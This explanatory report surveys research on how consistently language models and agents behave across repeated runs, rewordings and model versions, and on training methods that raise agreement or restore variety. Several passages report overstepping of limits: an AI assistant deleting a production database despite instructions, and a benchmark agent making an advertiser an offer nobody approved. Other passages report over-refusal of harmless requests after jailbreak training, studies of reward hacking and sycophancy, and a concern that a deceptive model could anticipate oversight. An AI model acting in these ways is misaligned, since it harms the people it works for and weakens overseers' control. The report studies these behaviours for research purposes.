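When a model answers a single question, a slight difference in wording often has no further effect, but an agent's action changes what the model sees next. If one run searches for a company's name and another for its product, they read different pages, which affect their later choices. If two runs have a 98% chance of choosing the same action at each step, they have only a 36% chance of still being on the same path after 50 steps (0.98⁵⁰).

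An agent can take different paths to the same result, and it can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. But it can't take back an email or a payment, so an agent that behaves well on nine runs out of ten can still do lasting damage on the tenth. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Succeeding every time

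*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. In the benchmark, an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer while following a company's rules. A program compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

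Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task passes eight runs in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but passes all eight runs on 90% of tasks.

Researchers usually estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The formula, which is the same one used in Humanity's First Exam, gives the chance that k runs drawn at random from those observed all succeed. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, so its estimated pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* describes this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience.

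That interpretation is too pessimistic if the agent's true success rate is 80%, because the chance would then be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is right on average but very noisy for a single task. With nine successes out of ten, the estimate rises to 20%, and with ten it is 100%. The estimate is much more useful when averaged over many tasks.

Even a high success rate may not be enough for an agent that works unsupervised. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their research, argues that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. An agent with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that chance to 90%.

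### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that can require web browsing, reading files and running code.
- τ-bench has 50 airline customer-service tasks, but 24 of them contain errors, so the researchers used the other 26.

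Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, though results can still vary because of factors such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of ordinary users.

Their main measure of repeatability, outcome consistency, depends on p, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

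outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, while one that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest would score 1.

With only five runs, the measure makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. The agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because so few runs often produce, by luck, many more successes than failures or the reverse.

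According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. The 30–75% range in the researchers' earlier post comes from the old formula, so it isn't comparable with the corrected scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over the two benchmarks.

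The table shows three of the agents. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column converts each score into the chance that two separate runs of a task both succeed or both fail.

| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Two runs agree |
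|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 75% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 89% |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its results matched across runs barely more often. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency has improved little over 24 months of model releases. Their combined reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

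### How much does accuracy explain?

Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although the researchers present their metrics as independent of it. Like agreement on single questions, it tends to be lowest when accuracy is near 50%. Claude 3 Haiku has high outcome consistency on GAIA mainly because it nearly always fails.

This also makes GPT-5.5's result on GAIA less surprising. When accuracy rises from 33% to 63%, it starts and ends at a similar distance from 50%, so the rise alone wouldn't make outcomes more consistent.

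After controlling for accuracy, the results differ between the two benchmarks. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku succeeds 20.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 fails 20.5% of the time, so their runs would agree equally often if agreement depended only on accuracy. GPT-5.5 is somewhat more consistent, at 0.83 against 0.76. With 26 tasks, though, a gap of about that size would appear if just three tasks went from four successes in five attempts to five.

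On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku is still more consistent than GPT-5.5. Its runs of the same task had different outcomes about 45% as often as two runs picked at random from the whole benchmark would. For GPT-5.5, the figure was about 54%.

The strongest agents look better on the dashboard than in the paper's summary. Averaged over both benchmarks, the four most accurate agents (75–80% accuracy) also have the four highest outcome-consistency scores (0.81–0.87). The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50% accuracy. Progress may therefore look slow partly because many models went from failing consistently to succeeding some of the time, and only the best now succeed consistently.

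### The same actions in a different order

When agents repeat a task, the mix of actions they take varies less than the order. Rabanser and colleagues measured the mix by comparing how often each kind of action appeared in different runs, and the order by counting the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. Averaged over the two benchmarks, agents scored 0.77–0.90 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0.58–0.78 for consistency in their order.

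Some of this gap comes from the measures themselves. Suppose one run searches, reads, searches and reads, while another searches twice and then reads twice. They contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, half the number of actions, so they score 0.5 on the second. Only a change in the mix lowers both scores. The gap shows that agents vary their plans, but its size doesn't show how much that variation matters.

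Taking steps in a different order is harmless if an agent is looking up two unrelated facts, but it matters more if the agent changes a booking before checking the fare rules. When an agent takes different paths on different runs, its work is also harder to audit and its costs are harder to forecast. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistent use of resources on GAIA, which implies that the standard deviation of quantities such as cost and time was about half their average. It scored 0.84 on τ-bench, which implies a standard deviation of less than a fifth of the average.

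Rewording also had more effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased the tasks, GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy on GAIA and all of it on τ-bench, while GPT-5.2 kept 73% on GAIA and 87% on τ-bench. They suggest that rewording matters less on τ-bench because an agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search. Their score compares average accuracy, so it misses gains and losses on individual tasks that cancel out.

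### Are larger models less consistent as agents?

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

GPT-5.5's results on GAIA fit that explanation. It had the most varied actions of the 15 agents and one of the lowest outcome-consistency scores. But varied actions don't reliably go with varied outcomes. Across all the agents on GAIA, the correlation between the scores for action order and outcome consistency is only about 0.25. A weak agent can fail in many different ways and still score high on outcome consistency. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku had the most varied actions of any agent, in both mix and order, yet its outcomes were more consistent than most.

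The companies don't publish the sizes of most of these models, either. The study sorts them into "efficient", "frontier" and "reasoning" models, so it compares product tiers, which also differ in age and training. A better test would run models of several sizes from one open family on tasks chosen so that each size succeeded equally often. Without that, the results are good evidence that a larger model isn't necessarily a more consistent agent, but weak evidence that size itself makes agents less consistent.

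Reasoning models were generally more reliable, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. They were not clearly more consistent on τ-bench. The comparison may be unfair to them because users can't set their temperature. They ran at their default settings, which can include random sampling, while the other models ran at temperature zero. Reasoning models are also more common among the study's newer releases, so the difference in settings could hide some progress over time.

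Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises with the number of actions an agent takes on SWE-bench. This measure describes the makeup of an agent's errors, not how often its results change, so the finding doesn't settle whether agents repeat their own results on long tasks.

On GAIA, most agents' outcomes became either steadily more consistent or steadily less consistent as the questions got harder. The agents that became more consistent were probably failing the hardest questions every time. The researchers had thought agents might instead vary most on medium-difficulty questions, where success is least certain.

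The authors also acknowledge that the study covers only two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A different scaffold could change the results. When the team audited its own, it found that the GAIA scaffold had given agents three ways to access the correct answers, including through copies of the benchmark online. The scaffold also lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included a spreadsheet and got perfect scores for outcome consistency on those tasks. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

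### Repeated runs of newer agents

More recent benchmarks also show large gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. The best agent in *CoworkerBench*, published in November 2026, was Astra 6.2 max, which solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 47 every time and 32 only some of the time, and it never solved the other 15.

If the agent had the same 68.2% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 97% of them at least once and 32% every time. It actually solved 84% at least once and 50% every time, so some of its failures came from tasks it consistently couldn't do. Still, its outcome changed between runs on a third of the tasks.

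Some of those failures were more serious than unfinished work. On half of the inconsistent tasks, the agent took an action that the task ruled out in at least one failed run. On one task, the agent completed the day's work successfully in some runs, but in others it made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. An employer who saw only a successful run would not know that the agent might do this.

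Agents also differ widely in how much their results vary on the same tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared recorded benchmark results with five fresh runs. Scores varied on 18% of the 50 repeated tasks for a GPT Sol model and on 46% for a Claude Sonnet model.

The agent ran each task five times. It passed 19.3% of individual runs, and it passed all five runs on 13.8% of tasks. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. Those 12 tasks accounted for about 70% of successful runs, so successes were far from randomly distributed across tasks.

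A recorded success can mislead because it is more likely than average to be a lucky run. In the same study, tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower when rerun and tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher, which is what chance would produce. These changes nearly canceled out, so the average score moved by at most 0.03 for any model.

An agent can also be consistent on one kind of task and inconsistent on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task and grouped the tasks as "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one attempt on 54% of the "go" tasks, and in all three attempts on 31%. On the "divert" tasks, both figures were zero because it failed every attempt. It was less consistent on the "stop" tasks than on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on the "stop"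 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved each "stop" task either all three times or not at all.

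## Can agreement be raised, or variety restored, and at what cost?

Developers can make a model's answers more consistent or restore some of their variety, but both usually have drawbacks. Training for agreement can entrench a wrong answer or teach a model to ignore details that matter, while training for variety can lower the quality of individual replies. Batch-invariant computation avoids these problems, but it only makes repeated replies to the same prompt identical.

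### Training on paraphrases

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) trained small models to check their answers against a rewording of the question. Each training example paired a multiple-choice question with a paraphrase. The model had to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that it would choose the same option for both.

To build the benchmark, Choi had two commercial models paraphrase questions from four existing tests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then answered all three wordings of each question, with the options in eight random orders. Choi kept only the questions that this model got right in every order for exactly one or two of the three wordings.

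Choi's measure of consistency, XParaCon, starts with the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question. It averages these over all the questions and takes the negative logarithm:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A rise of 1 means the average spread has halved. The table shows results before and after training, with the spread in percentage points.

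| Model | Questions | Accuracy | XParaCon | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 | 26.3 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
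| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency rose in five of the six comparisons, including Llama's in mathematics, where accuracy fell. The exception was Mistral, which became less consistent as it became more accurate. This isn't surprising, because accuracy can vary more between wordings as it approaches 50%.

A model that gets every wording wrong still gets the best possible XParaCon score, because its spread is zero. This helps explain why, before training, Mistral had a better XParaCon score in mathematics than Llama despite having less than half Llama's accuracy.

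Llama's gains may also be partly an artifact of how the questions were selected. Choi chose them because Llama's answers to them varied, so almost any change to the model could make those answers look more consistent. The other two models improved much less on general knowledge.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, taught models to answer an altered prompt the same way they had answered the plain one. They targeted sycophancy (a tendency to adopt the user's stated opinion) and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals).

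Irpan and colleagues used bias-augmented consistency training, a method from Chua and colleagues. It records the model's own reply to a plain question, adds a cue such as "I like answer A" to the question, and trains the model to give the recorded reply to the altered prompt. Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, which trains the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) to match across the two prompts on the text that ends both. This method doesn't use replies.

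Before training, Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions. This rose to 79.5% with the first method and 80.1% with the second, and accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and improved less, to 89.2% with the first method and 86.7% with the second. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1% and 87.8%, respectively.

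Using the model's own replies mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its ordinary accuracy fell to 66.4%.

The jailbreak results show a larger drawback. Training on recorded replies cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Activation training kept that share at 95.2%, but the attacks still succeeded 52.2% of the time. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they didn't test this.

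*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that researchers have also used consistency training to reduce persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from its assigned character.

### Paraphrasing the question before answering

A model can also paraphrase questions itself, without extra training. Faghih and colleagues had seven models reword each SimpleQA question several ways, then answer it with the rewordings in context. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models got right, got wrong or declined to answer, first with ordinary prompting and then with self-paraphrasing.

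| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers, which Faghih and colleagues describe as an improvement, but most of the six mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra right one. GPT-4.1 had the best result. Its right answers rose by 2.4 points, with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o became more cautious, and the share of its attempts that were right rose from 45% to 49%.

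The experiment measured correctness, so it doesn't show whether a model that paraphrases first also agrees with itself more across different wordings.

### The case for consistency as a general goal

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train for consistency in general instead of fixing each kind of inconsistency separately. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score each reply on its own. If one user says the food additive MSG is harmful and another says it is safe, a model can agree with both, and each reply may look acceptable until someone compares them.

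They propose a function, φ, that scores the replies to related prompts together. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximizes

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

where λ is the weight given to consistency. Consistent replies don't have to be identical, because φ can require opposite answers to opposite questions. It can also compare a model's description of itself with its behavior, for example by checking whether a model that claims 70% accuracy in mathematics achieves it.

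One objection is that someone still has to define consistency for every kind of question. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers conflict is usually easier than writing the right answer, and that existing models can do much of the judging.

The paper also discusses a safety concern that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help a deceptive model anticipate oversight. It argues in response that a model that accurately describes its own behavior should be easier to audit. The paper doesn't test either possibility.

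### Becoming consistently wrong

The main objection to consistency training is that a model might settle on a wrong answer, or give replies so vague that they never conflict. Pres and colleagues suggest combining the training with rewards for helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. They accept that consistency could make a model too rigid where context matters, and they leave open how large that effect would be.

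A simple example shows how much depends on the combination. Suppose a model gives the right answer to either of two wordings with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Then

average φ = −2p(1 − p)

φ reaches its maximum of zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Its slope is 4p − 2, so training on φ alone pushes p up if it starts above 0.5 and down if it starts below. Rewards for matching a majority vote have the same weakness.

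If the ordinary objective is accuracy, which is p, the slope becomes 1 + λ(4p − 2). When λ is below 0.5, the slope is always positive, so training moves the model toward the right answer from any starting point. When λ is 4, a model that starts below about 44% accuracy still ends up always wrong. The remedy therefore works in this example only if λ, the weight on consistency, is small enough.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested the objection on real models. Open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters were trained to have one of four bad habits, then given one of seven kinds of consistency training. Reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) became less common in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow bad examples) in 72%, and sycophancy in only 25%.

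In Africa and Mani's models, the two methods that Irpan and colleagues tested raised sycophancy by an average of 10 points (training on recorded replies) and 19 points (activation training), although the smaller increase could be due to chance. These results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because Africa and Mani's models were often already sycophantic on the plain prompts, so consistency training copied that behavior to the altered ones. Irpan and colleagues had acknowledged this risk, and in their jailbreak experiments they kept only plain prompts that the model already handled safely. In instruction-tuned Llama models, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points on average, compared with a rise of 19.8 points in the base versions.

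Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens fragile ones. Their results fit this, but their evidence about stability is indirect because they compare training replies from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, rather than one model's replies to varied prompts.

Some of the benefit didn't depend on consistency. Training models on their own greedy replies reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points but barely changed sycophancy.

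### Rewarding consistency when nobody knows the answer

Consistency can be combined with accuracy only if someone can check the answers. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld suggests rewarding consistency on philosophical questions, such as whether insects are conscious. People disagree about the answers to these questions, but they often agree about which answers should match.

In a preliminary test, Oesterheld had models rate 398 reworded critiques and the originals, then checked whether the more consistent models also did better on a standard critique-rating task. Across 32 models, inconsistency and rating error had a correlation of 0.38, or 0.19 with one outlier included.

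Oesterheld also varied the prompt and temperature of a single model, which is closer to what training would do. The correlation was 0.24 across 116 versions of GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 across 105 versions of Claude 3 Haiku. At 0.24, consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in error, so it would be a weak reward on its own. The estimates were noisy, and more samples might reveal a stronger relationship.

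A model could appear perfectly consistent by giving every critique the same rating. To prevent this, Oesterheld divides inconsistency by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. But Oesterheld acknowledges that a model could then improve its score by using extreme ratings more often.

### Restoring variety

Entropy controls can limit the loss of variety during RLVR. Other methods change preference tuning, the prompt or the reward.

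Diverse Preference Optimization, from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes preference tuning to make good but unusual replies more likely. The model writes many replies to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method marks the rarest of the high-scoring replies as preferred and the most common of the low-scoring ones as rejected, then trains the model on this pair with direct preference optimization (DPO).

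The new method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was asked to invent people, each with a first name, birthplace and job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. With the new method, these details were up to 30% more varied than the original model's and up to 46% more varied than with ordinary DPO. The replies also scored higher for quality than DPO's.

Along with their account of typicality bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which requires no training. The user asks the model for several possible replies and the probability of each, and can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. This could help because tuned models can often describe a distribution they fail to sample from. But the descriptions can also be unstable. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's lists of a traveler's likely destinations changed.

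*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method, MoDA, that lets users turn variety on and off. During training, the model answers each request six times, with a system prompt that assigns it a different numbered role each time ("You are role 1", and so on). Each reply earns a reward for quality. If its quality reaches a threshold based on the original model's replies to the same request, it also earns a bonus for how far its meaning is from the most similar of the other five. Without a role in the prompt, the model is meant to behave normally.

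When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3 8B gave 40 different answers, compared with 18 before training. With reasoning off, the average distance in meaning between its replies rose from 0.16 to 0.42 across four creative and scientific benchmarks. Without roles, its accuracy on seven general tests also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

MoDA directly rewards distance between embeddings, so a large rise in that measure is expected. A separate measure, based on whether replies imply each other, rose only from 0.43 to 0.48.

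With reasoning on, variety rose much more, with the average distance going from 0.17 to 0.70, but the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 90.3% to 83.9%, even without roles, so turning variety off didn't fully restore the original model's accuracy.

In one example, when asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*. But three of the titles began with "The Night", and one of those was a crime novel that seems a less obvious choice for such a list.

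### When should answers vary?

A factual question calls for one answer, so variation usually means more mistakes. Someone who asks for ideas gains little from hearing the same one again. Questions about what a group of people think are harder, because the best predictions for individuals can together give a wrong picture of the group.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 people with the same profile agree with a statement. A model that always predicts "agree" is correct for 70 of them and gives the same answer every time, but it misses the 30 who disagree. A model that predicts "agree" with 70% probability and "disagree" otherwise will, on average, reproduce the overall split but be correct for only 58 people (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), and two of its samples will match only 58% of the time.

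Huang and Lee found a conflict between individual and group accuracy in their survey simulations. They measured agreement between the model's answers and real people's answers, not among the model's own answers. They compared a casual prompt with a formal one that laid out each person's profile like a survey record. On the question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement score by 0.046, but it also moved the predicted distribution of answers 0.036 further from the real one, on a three-point scale.

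Unlike in the example above, Claude's score rose because its predictions became more spread out, not because its errors got smaller. This case was also an exception, since 15 of the 17 clear changes in distributional fit that Huang and Lee found across models, questions and prompts were improvements. Still, a prompt that looks better for individuals needs to be checked separately against the population.

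A model can be consistent across wordings even when its individual answers vary. Oesterheld's measure compares a model's average rating of each version over many samples, so a model that says "agree" 70% of the time under both wordings counts as perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues also allow φ to require different answers for users with different values.

Training toward a stable distribution would therefore suit questions of opinion better than training toward a single answer. Consistency training may not produce such a distribution by default. Irpan and colleagues suspect that training on recorded replies lowers a model's entropy because it teaches the model to reproduce specific wording.

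## Does more agreement make a model easier to predict?

A model whose answers agree more often is easier to predict, as long as the prompt, the settings and the model stay the same. If any of these changes, past answers can predict new ones poorly, however consistent they were. Greater agreement can also hide the model's uncertainty.

### From agreement to forecasts

With the earlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a forecaster who knows the most likely answer is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who has seen only one sample and predicts the same answer again is right 54% of the time, which is the probability that two samples agree. More samples narrow the gap. A forecaster who sees three and predicts the most common answer, choosing at random if all three differ, is right 60% of the time.

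Entropy sets a minimum for these success rates. If m is the modal share, no answer has a probability above m, so −log₂ p is at least −log₂ m for every answer. Entropy is the average of −log₂ p, which gives

H ≥ −log₂ m, and therefore m ≥ 2^(−H)

Entropy is 1.16 bits in this example, so the modal share must be at least 2^(−1.16), or about 45%. The same minimum applies to the chance that two samples agree, which in turn can't exceed the modal share:

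2^(−H) ≤ Σp² ≤ m, or here 45% ≤ 54% ≤ 70%

When answer entropy is low, someone who knows the model's most common answer is therefore guaranteed to forecast well. At 0.1 bits, that person is right at least 93% of the time. Forecasts can also be good when entropy is high. In the earlier example with thirty rare alternatives, the forecaster is right 70% of the time, although an entropy of 2.35 bits guarantees only 20%.

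### When the wording changes the modal answer

The bound assumes that the forecaster knows the modal answer to the exact prompt being forecast. Suppose model A always answers "yes" to one wording of a question and "no" to another, while model B answers "yes" 60% of the time to both. The table shows how often a forecaster is right after seeing a thousand samples.

| | Samples came from the same wording | Samples came from the other wording |
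|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% |

Model A has perfect agreement and zero entropy on each wording, but its answers to the two wordings differ, so a forecaster who uses samples from one wording to predict its answer to the other is always wrong.

If half the samples come from each wording, both models have a pooled entropy of about 1 bit. Model A's entropy comes entirely from the difference between wordings and model B's entirely from random sampling, so repeating one prompt would reveal only model B's uncertainty.

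Real models are rarely as extreme as model A, but rewording changed up to 23% of answers in Faghih and colleagues' tests. Small changes in wording can also matter for simple questions. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of their answers were "diamond". In a rerun on 44 models, the prompt asked for "a precious stone" instead, and 88% of answers were "diamond".

Samples from several wordings are more informative than the same number from one. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the spread of GPT-3.5's answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a right answer has less spread than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On trivia questions, twelve samples of one wording scored 83.5%, and three samples of each of four wordings scored 87.4%. Six samples, each from a different wording, did about as well as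 twelve from one. The test measured correctness, but the same reasoning applies to predicting the answer to a new wording.

Extra wordings raised the score of the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 79.2% to 83.6%, but raised the base version's score only from 87.5% to 88.1%. Differences between wordings also accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version than in the base version.

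### Tests with real forecasters

There is little direct evidence on whether low entropy helps an outside forecaster in practice. Abdellatif (2026) tested this one token at a time in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens of a larger model, which then accepts or rejects them. In this test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model made about 100,000 guesses for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

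When the larger model's entropy was lower, it accepted more of the small model's guesses, but the correlation was only −0.15 to −0.20, depending on the task. Chat had the highest entropy of the four tasks but also the highest acceptance rate, at 56.5%, compared with 51.8% for algebra. Abdellatif suggests that both models tend to use the same stock phrases in conversation, while the small model often gets the numbers wrong in algebra.

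The experiment may understate the value of low entropy. The small model proposed its second and third choices as well as its first, and most of those must fail when the larger model gives one token nearly all the probability. The acceptance rule also compares the two models' probabilities, so it can accept an unlikely token if both models give it a low probability. Still, the chat result illustrates that a forecaster with tendencies similar to a model's can predict it well even when entropy is fairly high.

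A model's answers can also be consistent but hard to predict from other models' answers. When Parikh asked for a fruit, Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" all eight times, while most models' answers were "apple". Fable's answers had zero entropy, but someone who predicted them from other models' answers would have been wrong every time.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran reasoning models ten times on each prompt, then trained a copy of each model to read a single run and estimate how often the other runs would reach the same final answer. For Qwen3.5-2B, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual rates. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the same runs without this training, and their estimates had correlations of 0.27 and 0.22.

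The probability that Qwen3.5-2B assigned to its final answer was an even weaker guide, with a correlation of 0.21. This is probably because the probability is calculated after the reasoning. Once the reasoning has settled on an answer, the probability can be close to 100%, even if another run would settle on a different one. A high probability is therefore poor evidence that the model would repeat its answer.

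The trained forecaster for Olmo 3 7B Think scored 0.57 on the kinds of question it had trained on, but between 0.01 and 0.24 on new datasets before further training. Levy and colleagues predicted how often an answer would recur, but did not examine whether forecasters succeed more often when entropy is low.

A record of past behavior helps only moderately with broader predictions. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show certain behaviors in evaluations. When they were given their own measured history, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with the results. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same history, reached 0.28. Models did no better with their own history than with another model's, so the useful information came from the record rather than from special self-knowledge.

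### When past answers go out of date

A developer can change a model's answers without much changing how consistent they are. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. When they repeated an opinion survey on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed. Between the two versions, 27% changed. A forecaster who expected GPT-3.5 to repeat its March answers would have been right about 97% of the time on a second March run, but only 73% of the time on the June version.

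Average scores can hide much of this change, as they do with rewording. GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell by about four points between versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

GPT-4 also became easier to predict on one task while getting worse at it. Chen and colleagues gave it 500 primes and 500 composites and asked whether each number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, because the June version called nearly every number composite. Guessing "composite" every time would have correctly predicted about 99% of that version's answers.

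Changes like these can happen without a new model name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan argues that studies of drift should first compare two sets of answers from an unchanged model, as Chen and colleagues did with their repeated surveys, to show how much change is noise.

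Kaplan also found that the effects of training can stay hidden until a user changes a setting. When it reasoned before answering, a small Qwen model trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful behaved no worse than one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Anyone who tested the model in only one mode would therefore have been misled about its behavior in the other.

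*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the most detailed recent record. Five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. For the Claude models and Gemini, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by slightly more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. The gap then grew slowly, reaching only 0.46 to 0.62 points for runs 25 days apart, so an old answer was still useful for predicting a later one.

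The exceptions were sudden changes, such as the one on September 27, when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The average difference between same-day runs fell from 0.66 to 0.46 points, so the chatbot's answers became more consistent. But the average size of its scores also fell, from 3.2 to 2.5, and its stated confidence dropped by about a point on a five-point scale. The new version was easier to predict from its own recent answers, but two weeks of answers from the old version were now misleading.

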